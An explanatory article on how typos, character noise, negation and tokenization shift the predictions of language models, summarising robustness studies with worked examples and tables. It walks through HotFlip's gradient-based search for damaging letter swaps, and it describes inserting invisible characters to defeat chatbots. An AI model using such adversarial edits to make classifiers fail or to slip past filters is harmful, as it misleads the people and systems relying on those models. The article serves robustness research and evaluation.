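# How small character edits and negation change the predictions of pretrained language models

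## Two kinds of small edit, and how a language model reads text

A pretrained language model is a program that has learned from a large body of text to predict missing or upcoming words. People then use it to classify texts, answer questions or write. Its predictions depend on the exact characters of its input, so an edit of one or two characters can change them, and sometimes it should. For example, replacing the "w" with a "t" in "The drug is now approved" gives "The drug is not approved", which reverses the meaning. Dropping a "p" instead gives "The drug is now aproved", a misspelling that readers easily correct. In a third version, "The drug is nto approved", the negation is misspelled, but readers still understand it as a negation.

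All three are character edits, which insert, delete, substitute or swap one or a few characters. The missing "p" is a meaning-preserving edit, so the prediction should stay the same. The other two are meaning-changing edits, so the prediction may have to change. Negation is common, appearing in over 28% of the sentences in English books according to counts cited by Tan and Blanco (2026) in *Not all Negation Cues are Equal*.

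Edit distance measures the size of such edits as the smallest number of single-character operations needed to turn one text into another. The version used below counts a swap of two neighbouring letters as one operation.

| Edited sentence | Distance from the original | Right answer to "Is the drug approved?" |
|---|---|---|
| The drug is not approved | 1 (w becomes t) | no |
| The drug is now aproved | 1 (one p deleted) | yes |
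| The drug is nto approved | 2 (w becomes t, then o and t swap) | no |

No cutoff on this scale separates typos from changes in meaning. A model that ignored every edit of distance 1 would correctly ignore the missing "p" but would also miss the "not". A model that ignored no edits would treat "aproved" as a change in meaning. Distance also doesn't identify the word that the writer of "nto" intended, because "not", "no", "to", "into" and "onto" are all one operation away. Under the older count, which has no swap operation, "not" is further away than the other four. A model has to infer the intended word from the rest of the sentence.

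The problem is general. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020), a theoretical paper on inputs altered to make a classifier fail, proves that constructing a distance measure that matches the task is as hard as solving the task. Under such a measure, texts with the same right answer always lie closer together than texts with different ones, so anyone who had it could label a new text by copying the label of its nearest labelled neighbour.

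Researchers who build typo tests mostly avoid this with a filter. Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, searched for the letter changes that do the most damage to a character-level news classifier. Replacing the "d" in "mood" with a capital "P" changed the label of a report on Soweto's centenary from "World", at 57% confidence, to "Sci/Tech", at 95%. But they allowed only changes that did not produce a known word, which rules out changing "now" to "not". Yu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions*, applied a similar rule in French. They left the accent on "où" ("where"), since "ou" means "or", and did not turn "d'eux" ("of them") into "deux" ("two"). The filter is sensible, but a good score on a filtered test is no evidence of how a model handles edits that turn one real word into another.

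### From characters to a prediction

Most models receive text as tokens rather than letters. A tokenizer, a fixed procedure that runs before the model, cuts the text into these tokens, which may be words, pieces of words, characters or bytes. A common word such as "approved" usually stays whole, while the misspelling "aproved" may well be split into several tokens, a change called re-segmentation. Each token is an entry in a fixed vocabulary, and for each entry the model stores an embedding, which is a list of numbers (a vector) adjusted during training. "Now" and "not" are separate entries, and nothing in the embedding lookup records that they share two letters.

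The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each of which updates the vector at every position. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Language Models to Input Perturbations* (Moradi and Samwald, 2021) tested BERT-large, among other models. BERT-large has 24 layers, vectors of 1,024 numbers and 340 million adjustable parameters. Current models are often far larger, but a layer still has the same two main parts.

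One part is a set of attention heads (16 per layer in BERT-large), which carry information between positions. From each token's current vector, a head computes three shorter vectors, called a query, a key and a value. To update "approved" in "The drug is not approved", the head multiplies the query of "approved" with the key of each token it can attend to, which gives each of those tokens a score. Suppose, with invented numbers and only three tokens, that the scores are 1 for "drug", 0 for "is" and 2 for "not". The head raises e to each score and divides by the total, an operation called softmax, to get weights of 0.24, 0.09 and 0.67. It then adds up the three values in those proportions. The vector at "approved" now carries much information from "not". If the weight for "not" had been near zero, this head would have passed on almost none of that information.

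The other part is a feed-forward layer, which works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a learned matrix, which usually makes it wider, applies a simple nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by a second learned matrix to restore the original width. The model adds the output of both parts to the existing vector rather than overwriting it, so a trace of the original token can survive through many layers.

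The model converts a final vector into one score, or logit, for each vocabulary entry, and softmax turns these scores into probabilities. The meaning of these probabilities depends on the kind of model.

An encoder model such as BERT is trained to predict hidden tokens from the text on both sides. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) gave RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, the sentence "I really ___ the flight", and it suggested "enjoyed", "liked", "loved" and "regret". All four words fit the gap, and a model can predict hidden tokens well without keeping close track of whether a sentence is positive or negative. To sort texts with an encoder, developers usually add a small classifier on top and train both on labelled examples, a step called fine-tuning.

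A decoder model, the design behind most current large language models, predicts the next token and computes the vector at each position from only that token and the ones before it. When a decoder processes "The drug is not approved", it computes the vectors for "The drug is" without using "not", and does not revise them later. Only the vectors for "not" and the tokens after it can reflect the negation, whereas an encoder can update the vectors at every position. People can ask a decoder a question in words and either let it write an answer or compare the probabilities it gives to a list of permitted answers, as Yu and colleagues did.

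An edit therefore affects the prediction by shifting the model's vectors. *Invariant Atoms* (Ahtesham and Zhong, 2026) represents this shift as the vector for the edited text minus the vector for the original. Ahtesham and Zhong hypothesize that changes in meaning move the vector along a limited set of recurring directions, and that changes in form alone move it little along those directions. If they are right, the direction of the shift matters as well as its length, and a model could in principle respond strongly to "not" and hardly at all to "aproved", though whether it does so for a given edit has to be tested.

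### Invariance and sensitivity

Invariance requires a model's answer to stay the same when an edit leaves the right answer unchanged, and sensitivity requires it to change correctly when an edit alters the right answer. Researchers often call both "robustness", as Moradi and Samwald do in their definition, but a model can meet one requirement and fail the other. For example, a program that answers "yes" to every question about the drug is perfectly invariant to typos but fails whenever an edit changes the right answer to "no". *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) gives the same warning about models that produce generic text whatever the input.

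Chen, Ji and Evans (2022), in *Balanced Adversarial Training*, have the best names for the two failures. Write f(x) for the model's answer to a text x that it gets right, O(x) for the right answer, and x′ for the edited text:

- a *fickle* failure: O(x′) = O(x), but f(x′) ≠ f(x);
- an *obstinate* failure: O(x′) ≠ O(x), but f(x′) = f(x).

They chose new terms because the existing ones can be confusing. For instance, an "invariance-based" adversarial example is one where the model is too invariant. In one of their obstinate cases, BERT fine-tuned to recognise duplicate questions still matched "What's the main difference between digital and analog?" with a question about the "sameness" of the two, at 97.6% confidence.

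Their experiment also suggests that the two demands can conflict, because teaching a model to ignore small changes can teach it to ignore some that matter. They trained BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another while randomly replacing words with synonyms, so that it would learn to ignore such changes. Attacks with synonyms then succeeded 11% of the time, down from 36%, but attacks with antonyms, which should change the answer, succeeded 63% of the time, up from 56%. These edits replace whole words, so the figures don't measure how strong the conflict is for typos.

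Larger models have had the same problem. In *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, Ismailov and Asanova (2025) gave six leading models of the time 50 programming problems and changed single pivotal words, such as "max" to "min". They ran each generated program on the tests for the *original* problem. If it still passed, the model had ignored the change. Only 54% of the programs stopped passing. That figure probably overstates how often the models adapted, since a program that was simply broken would also fail the tests.

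How a prediction should change depends on the task as well as the edit. "The drug is now approved" and "The drug is not approved" are both health news, so a model that sorts articles by topic should give them the same label. A model that answers whether the drug may be sold should give opposite answers. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore separate invariance tests, where the prediction should stay the same, from directional tests, where the tester states in advance which way it should move. They also test negated sentences that have no sentiment, such as "This aircraft is not private", which a model should label neutral. Three commercial sentiment services misjudged at most 8% of plain neutral sentences such as "That is a private aircraft", but between 40% and 74% of the negated ones. BERT misjudged 98% of the negated sentences, but this is weak evidence that it mishandles negation, because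 it also misjudged 95% of the plain ones. It probably failed on the plain ones because its fine-tuning data had only positive and negative labels.

### Accuracy, relative drop and flips

Suppose a model sorts 100 news items into four topics and gets 80 right. A tester adds a typo to each item. Six of the 80 right answers become wrong, two of the 20 wrong answers become right, and three items move from one wrong topic to another.

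Accuracy on edited text is 80 − 6 + 2 = 76%. The relative drop is clean accuracy minus edited accuracy, divided by clean accuracy, or (80 − 76) / 80 = 5%. Dividing makes it easier to compare models with different clean accuracies. In Yu and colleagues' French tests, the heavier level of edits lowered the accuracy of Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, from 73.96% to 72.17%, a loss of 1.79 points and a relative drop of 2.4%.

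The flip rate is the share of predictions that change at all, here 6 + 2 + 3 = 11%. Zhao and Yang (2026) define it this way in *Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Domain-Specific Prompt Perturbations in Public Health Applications*. *Fragile Reasoning* (2026) counts only right answers that turn wrong, which here gives six flips, or 6% of all items and 7.5% of those the model first got right. Figures from different papers are comparable only if they use the same definition and denominator.

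Flips matter because they can cancel out in average accuracy. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) put thousands of meaningless made-up words in front of exam questions. This is a much larger change than a typo, but it raises the same measurement problem. GPT-4.1's average accuracy on one set of questions did not change, but its chance of answering an individual question correctly shifted by 4.3 percentage points on average, up for some questions and down for others. On the worst-hit tenth of the questions, it fell by 19.7 points. For the newer GPT-5.5, the average shift was 2.4 points. These figures exclude the variation that comes from running the same question twice. Any flip rate needs a similar precaution when a model picks its words partly at random.

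Yu and colleagues found that the losses were concentrated in cases where the model's top two answers had nearly equal scores before the edit. In those cases, a small change in the scores is enough to reverse their order.

A model that changes a correct answer after a typo is added has made an error, but after a negation is added, the error can be keeping the original answer. Suppose a model answers one yes-or-no question about each of 100 sentences like the one about the drug, and gets 80 right. One tester adds a typo to every sentence, and another adds a "not" that reverses every correct answer.

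| Edit | Accuracy if no answer flips | Accuracy if every answer flips |
|---|---|---|
| Typo | 80% | 20% |
| Negation | 20% | 80% |

A flip rate of zero is ideal in the first row and the worst possible result in the second. Negation doesn't change a text's topic, so for topic labels the second row would match the first.

The relative drop does not have this problem if the tester has corrected the labels. Moradi and Samwald corrected them by hand for 200 negated texts per dataset. BERT's score for classifying questions by type fell from 90.4 to 89.1, a relative drop of 1.4%, which is too small to mean much with 200 texts. Its score for classifying the sentiment of film reviews, where "not" often matters, fell from 92.2 to 84.6, a relative drop of 8.2%.

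Both measures still use only the final answer. If adding "not" lowers the probability of "yes, the drug is approved" from 95% to 60%, the model has moved in the right direction but is still wrong. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) measures the shift and the accuracy separately. Most of the models it tested were far less accurate on negated prompts than on plain ones, even though the negation did change their scores.

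## How one changed character alters the tokens a model receives

One wrong letter can change all of a word's tokens or leave nearly all of them unchanged, depending on how the tokenizer works and what text it was trained on.

The most common method is byte-pair encoding (BPE), a data compression technique that *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (2015) adapted to splitting words. BPE starts from single characters and counts how often each pair of neighbouring symbols occurs in a body of text. It joins the most frequent pair into a new symbol, counts again, and repeats for as many merges as the developer chooses. It never merges symbols across word boundaries. Frequent words usually end up as single symbols, and rare ones stay in pieces.

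### Byte-pair encoding on five words

Suppose the training text consists of "proved" six times, "moved" five times, "used" four times, "print" three times and "over" twice, and the vocabulary starts with the 26 letters. (The original method also adds a symbol to the end of every word, which this example omits.) The adjacent letters "e" and "d" occur 6 + 5 + 4 = 15 times, more than any other pair, so they merge first.

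| Merge | New symbol | Occurrences | Found in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | e + d = ed | 15 | proved, moved, used |
| 2 | o + v = ov | 13 | proved, moved, over |
| 3 | ov + ed = oved | 11 | proved, moved |
| 4 | p + r = pr | 9 | proved, print |
| 5 | pr + oved = proved | 6 | proved |

To tokenize a word, BPE splits it into letters and applies the merges in the same order. For "proved", all five merges apply and the result is one token. If the "v" is changed to a "c", merge 1 still produces "ed" and merge 4 still produces "pr", but merges 2, 3 and 5 can't apply because they require the "v". The result for "proced" is four tokens: "pr", "o", "c" and "ed".

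Token-edit distance measures this change by counting edits in tokens instead of characters, with no swap operation. Here it is 4, because four tokens replace the single token "proved". The model no longer uses the embedding it learned for "proved".

| Edit | Tokens before | Tokens after | Token-edit distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| proved → oroved | proved | o, r, oved | 3 |
| proved → proced | proved | pr, o, c, ed | 4 |
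| proved → porved | proved | p, o, r, v, ed | 5 |
| moved → loved | m, oved | l, oved | 1 |

The edit in the last row changes the meaning but has the smallest distance in the table. So counting tokens is no better than counting characters for telling a typo from a change in meaning.

Real tokenizers behave in much the same way. *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi et al., 2026) lists how several of them handle "doctor" and the typo "doctro". The tokenizers of GPT-2, GPT-4o and Llama 3.2 all keep "doctor" whole. GPT-2's and GPT-4o's split "doctro" into "doct" and "ro", Llama 3.2's splits it into "do", "ct" and "ro", and the tokenizer of mBERT, a multilingual version of BERT, splits it into "doc" and "tro". But a common typo such as "teh" may have its own token if the tokenizer was trained on web text that contained it often enough.

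### Words, pieces, characters and bytes

BPE is a subword method, so its tokens can be smaller than a word but larger than a character. The other designs handle the same typo differently.

| Tokenizer | "proved" | "proced" | Token-edit distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-word | proved | unknown | 1 |
| Subword (the BPE above) | proved | pr, o, c, ed | 4 |
| Character | p, r, o, v, e, d | p, r, o, c, e, d | 1 |
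| Byte | 112, 114, 111, 118, 101, 100 | 112, 114, 111, 99, 101, 100 | 1 |

The whole-word tokenizer has a distance of only 1, but it loses the most information. It gives every word outside its vocabulary the same "unknown" token, so the model can't distinguish "proced" from "porved" or from a rare surname. The character and byte tokenizers keep five of the six original tokens. They differ mainly on characters other than plain English letters, such as "é", which is one character but two bytes in the usual encoding.

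Smaller tokens make inputs longer. Altıntaş and colleagues counted 4.40 tokens per English word for ByT5's byte tokenizer, against 1.15 for mBERT's subword tokenizer. Longer sequences require more computation, which is one reason most developers use subword tokenizers despite their fragility.

Subword tokenizers differ in how they build their vocabularies. WordPiece, which BERT uses, merges symbols as BPE does but picks the merge that makes the training text most probable. Unigram starts with a very large set of pieces and removes the least useful ones. Many current tokenizers can represent a character missing from their vocabulary as bytes. mBERT's tokenizer can't, so it replaces the Turkish word "ineğin" ("the cow's") with the unknown token, even though it splits the misspelling "inekin" into two known pieces.

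### Random typos compared with missing words

*When Is Noise Response Universal?* (Tao, Friedland and Kong, 2026) helps show how much this fragmentation matters by comparing two kinds of random damage. Character noise replaces each character with a random one with probability ε, and word dropout deletes each word with probability ε. The corruption rate ε ranged from 0 to 50%.

Nine of the models Tao and colleagues tested were sentence-embedding models, which turn a whole sentence into one vector so that sentences with similar meanings get similar vectors. They scored these models by how well the similarities between vectors matched human ratings. Another 18 were decoders with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. For these, they measured how far the noise shifted the next-token probabilities, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical probabilities and can't exceed about 0.69.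 They subtracted the divergence from 1 to get a measure of agreement, which is 1 when the probabilities are identical and falls as they diverge.

They fitted each model's results with the same curve:

score(ε) / score(0) = A·e^(−kε) + (1 − A)

A is the part of the score that noise can remove, 1 − A is the part that remains however much noise is added, and k sets how fast the score falls. For the embedding models, A was almost exactly 1, so k alone describes the curve.

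| | Word dropout | Character noise |
|---|---|---|
| k, embedding models | 1.41–1.57 | 5.68–8.70 |
| Score left at a 10% rate, embedding models | 87–89% | 51–63% |
| Variation between embedding models | 2.2% | 14.2% |
| Variation between decoders | 2.0% | 4.8% |

Variation here means the standard deviation across models divided by their mean, averaged over noise levels. The results to explain are that character noise does much more damage at the same rate and that models vary more in how they respond to it.

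Tao and colleagues trace both effects to re-segmentation, in which the tokenizer splits a word into different tokens. Changing a letter causes this, unlike deleting a whole word. Across five tokenizers, character noise changed the token sequence 4 to 10 times as much as word dropout at the same corruption rate, measured by edit distance.

At the same rate, however, character noise alters more words than word dropout removes. The following rough calculation is not in their paper. A five-letter word stays intact under 10% character noise only if all five letters do, which has a probability of 0.9^5, or 59%. The noise therefore alters about 41% of such words, while 10% word dropout removes 10%. A fairer comparison is with dropping 41% of the words. With k at 1.5, that leaves e^(−1.5 × 0.41), or about 54% of the score. The embedding models kept 51–63% under 10% character noise, and the same formula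 with their fitted values of k gives 42–57%, so 54% is in both ranges.

The same reasoning predicts k. At low rates, character noise affects about five times as many five-letter words as word dropout does, so k should be about 5 × 1.5 = 7.5. The average over the nine models is 7.6. The close match is partly luck, since real words vary in length, and the estimate gets worse at high rates, where many words have several wrong letters. Still, the match suggests that a misspelled word helped these models about as little as a missing one, and that most of the difference in severity comes from the number of words affected.

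Much of the gap in token-edit distance between character noise and word noise arises because character noise changes more words. At a 10% rate, character noise produced 6 to 10 times the token-edit distance but changed about four times as many words, so the distance per changed word was roughly 1.5 to 2.5 times as large. Token-edit distance also doesn't predict the harm very well. When Tao and colleagues compared edits with the same token-edit distance, word edits moved the sentence vector about three times as far as character edits.

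The number of words affected is the same for every model, so it can't explain why the models differ. Severity explains part of the difference in variation, since curves that fall further have more room to separate. But k also varied more under character noise, by 13.1% against 4.3%. Some difference between the models must be responsible, and the tokenizer is the obvious candidate.

The evidence that tokenization causes this sensitivity is good but incomplete. Among embedding models with the same tokenizer, the variation under character noise fell from 14.2% to between 5.6% and 8.6%. But models that share a tokenizer often share other features too. Tao and colleagues also gave four encoders the same extra training. At 10% character noise, the character-level encoder kept 70% of its score, while the three subword encoders kept 49–55%. Missing words affected all four about equally.

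A further test grouped the corrupted characters into contiguous blocks without changing the overall corruption rate. With blocks of 12, the token-edit distance halved and the variation between models fell from 14.3% to 5.6%. But blocks also touch fewer words, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of re-segmentation.

For decoders, the tokenizer explains less. The variation is small to begin with, and scaling the divergence another way shrinks the contrast to 5.7% for word dropout against 7.0% for character noise. The individual results also suggest other causes. At 10% character noise, the divergence ranged from 0.24 to 0.36 across all 18 models. The seven Qwen2.5 models covered most of that range, from 0.27 to 0.36, and the 32- and 72-billion-parameter versions had the largest shifts of all. These seven models share a tokenizer, so their vocabulary can't explain the differences among them,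 though a shift in probabilities doesn't necessarily mean a wrong answer.

### Changing only the tokenizer

To isolate the effect of the tokenizer, Altıntaş and colleagues trained 14 models, each with about a billion parameters excluding embeddings, using existing tokenizers from models such as GPT-2, GPT-4o and Qwen3. The models had the same architecture, sources of training text and number of training steps, and tokens shared between vocabularies started with the same embedding.

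The test questions were easy, such as completing "The capital of France is" from four options, so that most models would answer the unaltered versions correctly. Native speakers then wrote altered versions in five languages. The table shows the relative drop in accuracy for some of the English edits.

| Tokenizer | Spelling mistakes | Typos | Neighbouring-key errors | Deleted characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
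| ByT5 (bytes) | 6% | 17% | 19% | 9% |
| TokenMonster | 10% | 8% | 22% | 4% |
| GPT-4o | 12% | 24% | 13% | 18% |
| Llama 3.2 | 14% | 8% | 12% | 17% |
| Average of all 14 | 14% | 15% | 18% | 13% |

The row names refer only to the tokenizers, so the GPT-4o row does not measure GPT-4o itself. The order of the rows changes from column to column, probably in part because the samples are small. The English set has 1,180 questions spread over 42 kinds of edit, or about 28 for each.

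Fragmentation is not the whole problem. A typo changes only one or two of the byte tokenizer's tokens, yet the ByT5 model, which uses that tokenizer, does slightly worse than average on typos and neighbouring-key errors, although it loses the least from spelling mistakes. It was also trained on less text, because all the models were trained on the same number of tokens and bytes are short. ByT5's training text came to 100 gigabytes, compared with between 216 and 477 for the others. But the pattern stayed the same when Altıntaş and colleagues retrained four of the models on equal amounts of text.

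The model using TokenMonster had the smallest average drop in accuracy across all kinds of edit and all languages, 17% against 24% for the typical model. TokenMonster is a subword tokenizer with only 32,000 tokens, learned entirely from English. It looks ahead before splitting text and avoids having several versions of the same word, such as "hello" with and without a space in front. Altıntaş and colleagues suspect that this consistency helps. The model was also the least accurate on clean questions, at 76% against an average of 84%, so its accuracy had less room to fall.

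One of their examples involves no fragmentation, because "week" and "weak" are both single tokens. When they changed "week" to "weak" in "The number of days in a week is", 6 of the 14 models switched to a wrong answer. The filters commonly used in typo tests would have excluded this edit because it produces a real word. The model receives an ordinary but wrong token, and only the rest of the sentence can reveal the mistake.

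Larger models also had these problems. With the Llama 3.2 tokenizer, the average drop was 26% at 300 million parameters, 26% at one billion and 22% at seven billion. Size made a difference only for noise, the category that includes typos.

The choice of tokenizer clearly affects how a model handles typos, but these results don't support the rule that fewer changed tokens mean fewer errors. The tokenizers also differ in several ways, including vocabulary size, training text and the treatment of spaces, so it is hard to attribute the effect to any one feature.

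### Changing only the tokens

A typo changes both the letters of a word and how the tokenizer splits it. These two effects can be separated because a subword vocabulary usually allows many ways to split the same word. With the toy vocabulary above, "proved" can also be split into "pr" and "oved", or into "p", "r", "ov" and "ed". There are 11 possible splits in total, and BPE always picks the same one. In *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, Jain, Day and Can (2026) gave models the other splits, a procedure called retokenization, which changes the tokens but keeps every letter the same.

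Models can read words split into unusual tokens, even though they learn from standard segmentations. Jain and colleagues gave OLMo-2-7B, an open decoder, a passage whose tokens had been split again where possible, told the model that the next text was identical, and measured how well it predicted the normal version. Its average surprisal, which is the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct token, fell from about 2.5 to 0.06, equivalent to raising the typical probability of the correct token from 8% to 94%. This drop shows that the model recognised the words in their unusual form, an ability it acquired gradually during training.

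The recognition is incomplete, however. Jain and colleagues also measured how far retokenization moved the vector at the last token of a prompt. The average shift shrank over training in every layer except the last, where it grew. Typos produced the same pattern.

Splitting the same text into different tokens can cause errors by itself. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming tasks, the instruction-tuned version of OLMo-2-7B failed more often when its prompts were retokenized without changing any letters, and more aggressive retokenization made it fail more.

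The model failed less often with typos than with retokenized prompts, even though typos change the letters as well as the tokens. Jain and colleagues take this as a sign that changing the text itself leads the model to a wider range of solutions, some of them correct.

There are simpler explanations. Retokenized prompts were longer than prompts with typos, which suggests that they contained more fragmented words. The typos also appeared only in the plain-language description of each task, not in the code around it. And a model's training probably included many misspelled words split in the standard way, but hardly any correct words split in a non-standard way. We therefore can't use the comparison to work out how much of a typo's harm comes from re-segmentation and how much from the wrong letter. To separate the two, an experiment would have to match the conditions word by word, breaking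 each retokenized word into as many pieces as its misspelled counterpart.

The size of the effect also depends on the model. Qwen3-8B solved the programming tasks almost as often from retokenized prompts as from normal ones, while the performance of Gemma and Pythia models dropped much more. Two models can thus receive equally fragmented words but differ greatly in how well their later layers recover the words from the fragments.

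## How often character edits change predictions

The share of predictions that change depends heavily on how a tester chooses the edits. Some tests alter characters at random. Others imitate typing errors, such as hitting a neighbouring key. Adversarial tests search for the edits that most damage a particular model's performance.

Sources differ on which edits count as "realistic". *Should We Type or Talk to LLM Agents?* (2026) uses mistakes people make in ordinary typing on a QWERTY keyboard. Tran's (2026) software catalogue of text edits, *perturber*, also classes common misspellings, phonetic slips and missing spaces as realistic, but lists random typos separately. Tran notes that two studies of "typos" may have made quite different edits.

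### Average and worst-case results

Random and realistic tests estimate a model's average performance, while adversarial tests look for the worst case. Let S(x) be the set of edits that a test allows for a text x, all of which preserve its meaning. As before, f(x′) is the model's answer to the edited text x′, and O(x) is the right answer.

- *Average error* is the share of edits in S(x) for which f(x′) ≠ O(x), averaged over all texts.
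- *Worst-case error* is the share of texts for which at least one edit in S(x) gives f(x′) ≠ O(x).

A news item with 200 letters has 5,000 possible one-letter substitutions, since each letter can become any of 25 others. If 10 of these make a classifier fail, a random substitution will do so 0.2% of the time, but a thorough search will always find one that does. On a dataset of such items, the classifier would have an average error of 0.2% and a worst-case error of 100%.

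An attack's success rate measures how often a search finds an edit that fools the model, not the chance that a random typo will. A low error rate on random typos likewise does not show that the model is safe from someone who picks the letters deliberately. Allowing more edits affects the two rates differently, because two substitutions give about 12.4 million combinations and the search still needs only one that changes the prediction. Because a practical search can miss damaging edits, its success rate is a lower bound on the worst-case error.

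### How HotFlip finds damaging letters

HotFlip, the method Ebrahimi and colleagues published in 2017, searches for damaging letters without trying them all. It needs access to the classifier's internal parameters and works as follows:

1. Represent each character as a list of zeros with a single 1, whose place in the list identifies the letter.
2. Run the classifier and compute its loss J, the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the right label. A higher loss means a worse prediction.
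3. Work backwards through the network to compute the gradient. For every position in the text and every possible letter, this gives the rate at which J would rise if that letter's entry in the list increased.
4. Estimate the effect of replacing letter a with letter b as the derivative for b minus the derivative for a.
5. Apply the swap with the largest estimate, then repeat the procedure on the edited text.

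If the derivatives for the last letter of "mood" were 0.2 for "d", 1.4 for "P" and −0.3 for "x" (invented numbers), HotFlip would estimate that "mooP" raises the loss by 1.2 and "moox" lowers it by 0.5. It gets the estimates for all 5,000 substitutions in the example above from one forward and one backward pass, whereas testing them directly would take 5,000 forward passes. The estimates are approximate because a derivative describes a tiny change, while a swap changes an entry from 0 to 1.

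The best first swap may not be part of the best combination of swaps, so Ebrahimi and colleagues used a beam search, which keeps the ten most promising sets of edits at each step. They also treated insertions and deletions as a series of substitutions, since adding or removing a letter shifts the letters after it.

HotFlip attacked a classifier that sorted news items into four topics and mislabelled 8.27% of unedited ones. The attack's success rate was 98.16%. It could change up to 10% of an item's characters, but needed to change only 4.18% on average to produce a wrong label with at least 50% confidence. People's median accuracy fell only slightly, from 87.49% on unedited items to 85.71% on edited ones.

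The edits caused errors by changing how the network represented the words. When "local" became "loral", the words closest to the network's vector for "loral" were "moral" and "coral", and "local" was not among the top five. But this was a small character-level network that predates BERT, so the 98% figure is weak evidence of how vulnerable current language models are.

### Earlier pretrained models and a single typo

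Moradi and Samwald argued in 2021 that worst-case inputs are too rare to show how a model copes with everyday text. They tested BERT and three other pretrained models with automatic edits that required no knowledge of the model. RoBERTa and XLNet were the same size as BERT but trained differently. ELMo, an older design, builds its word vectors from characters.

Their seven character edits were inserting, deleting or repeating a letter, replacing a letter with its keyboard neighbour, swapping two neighbouring letters, changing case, and using a misspelling from a Wikipedia list. They fine-tuned the models on clean text and edited only the test texts. The table shows scores before and after a single swap of two letters.

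| Task | BERT | RoBERTa | XLNet | ELMo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying questions by type (TREC) | 90.4 → 76.5 | 93.1 → 76.7 | 92.0 → 75.2 | 84.8 → 75.6 |
| Sentiment of film reviews (SST) | 92.2 → 78.3 | 94.0 → 76.2 | 93.1 → 73.8 | 87.6 → 78.1 |
| Finding names in news (CoNLL-2003) | 92.6 → 82.5 | 93.3 → 83.1 | 92.7 → 82.7 | 90.2 → 82.2 |
| Similarity of two sentences (STS) | 82.5 → 74.3 | 83.9 → 75.1 | 83.3 → 74.6 | 80.7 → 73.8 |
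| Choosing an answer (WikiQA) | 91.6 → 81.9 | 94.9 → 83.2 | 93.4 → 81.9 | 85.5 → 78.3 |

The sentiment scores are accuracies, and the similarity scores are correlations with human ratings. The other rows use F1, which combines the share of relevant cases a model finds with the share of its findings that are correct. Because these measures differ, comparing models within a row is safer than comparing scores across tasks.

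ELMo had the lowest scores on unedited text, but its scores usually dropped the least when the text was edited. On question types, it lost an average of 8.8 points across the seven edits, compared with 15.8 for BERT and 17.1 for RoBERTa. Moradi and Samwald suggest that ELMo's character-based design helped.

Adding more edits after the first lowered accuracy surprisingly little. BERT's accuracy at classifying question types fell 15.8 points with one edit and 18.3 points with up to four. The first edit made 17% of the correct answers wrong, and if each later edit independently did the same, four would make about half of them wrong. Perhaps one edit was already enough to change the answers to most of the vulnerable questions. Many texts may also have received fewer than four edits, because four was only the maximum.

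The Wikipedia misspellings hurt performance the most, lowering BERT's score on question types to 58.4. This is surprising because BERT's training text probably contained common misspellings more often than random ones.

Twenty participants judged a sample of texts that covered all the character edits and three mild word edits. They found that 94% of the texts were understandable and kept their meaning, so unreadable texts can't explain most of these losses.

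### Noise after every character

Newer models can handle much heavier edits, though their performance varies greatly. In *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations*, Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025) inserted one, two or three invisible characters after every letter, space and punctuation mark to discourage students from pasting exam questions into a chatbot. With one insertion after each character, "the" becomes six tokens, three of which are noise.

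The test used GSM8K, a set of school maths problems with whole-number answers. Some of the models have a thinking mode, in which they write out a long chain of reasoning before answering. The table shows the percentage of problems solved.

| Model | Clean | 1 inserted | 2 inserted | 3 inserted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 94.4 | 88.5 | 80.0 | 70.6 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 96.3 | 82.2 | 61.0 | 32.8 |
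| Qwen3-235B, thinking | 96.4 | 79.8 | 52.2 | 36.6 |
| Qwen3-235B, non-thinking | 94.8 | 66.3 | 34.3 | 19.9 |
| Qwen3-30B, thinking | 95.6 | 57.5 | 7.0 | 2.2 |
| Qwen3-30B, non-thinking | 94.1 | 43.4 | 4.7 | 2.6 |

All six configurations scored between 94% and 97% on clean problems, so their clean scores don't predict these differences. Within a family, larger models did better. But Llama 3.1-70B solved 10.0% of the problems with one insertion, far fewer than the smaller Qwen3-30B, so size is a poor predictor of performance across families.

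The insertions break up words and add meaningless tokens. To separate these effects, Zhuo and colleagues gave models the clean problems with every character as its own token.

| Model | Normal tokens | One token per character |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 95.6 | 93.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 93.2 | 86.8 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 85.3 | 58.6 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 58.9 | 24.0 |
| Llama 3.1-70B | 93.6 | 88.3 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 82.8 | 69.6 |

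Splitting the words into characters lowered Qwen3-30B from 94.1% to 91.4% in this test, and also adding a noise character after each character lowered it to 43.4%. If the two effects add up, splitting the words accounts for 2.7 of the 50.7 points lost, and the noise for the rest. Splitting the words is a serious problem by itself for the smallest models.

#### Length and type of noise

Longer inputs made the noise more harmful. Zhuo and colleagues put irrelevant background text before the problems. Without noise, the longest background text barely affected Qwen3-30B in non-thinking mode, which still solved 93.2% of the problems. With one insertion per character, the same text cut the model's score from 43.4% to 5.2% in non-thinking mode and from 57.5% to 22.3% in thinking mode.

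Predictable noise was easier to handle. Qwen3-30B solved 67.1% of the problems when the noise was always the same invisible character, but 2.2% when the characters came from the full set of 256. Varying the number of inserted characters also lowered the score. The non-thinking score was 43.4% with exactly one insertion per character of text, but 25.8% with zero, one or two at random, which adds the same number on average.

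Visible noise generally did more harm. Repeating a single symbol, the asterisk, did about as much harm as using the full set of invisible characters. Qwen3-30B scored 3.2% with one "A" after every character, lower than with two. The tokenizer often merged the single "A" with a neighbouring letter, so the model received misleading pieces instead of separate letters and noise. When Zhuo and colleagues forced one token per character, one "A" no longer did more harm than two.

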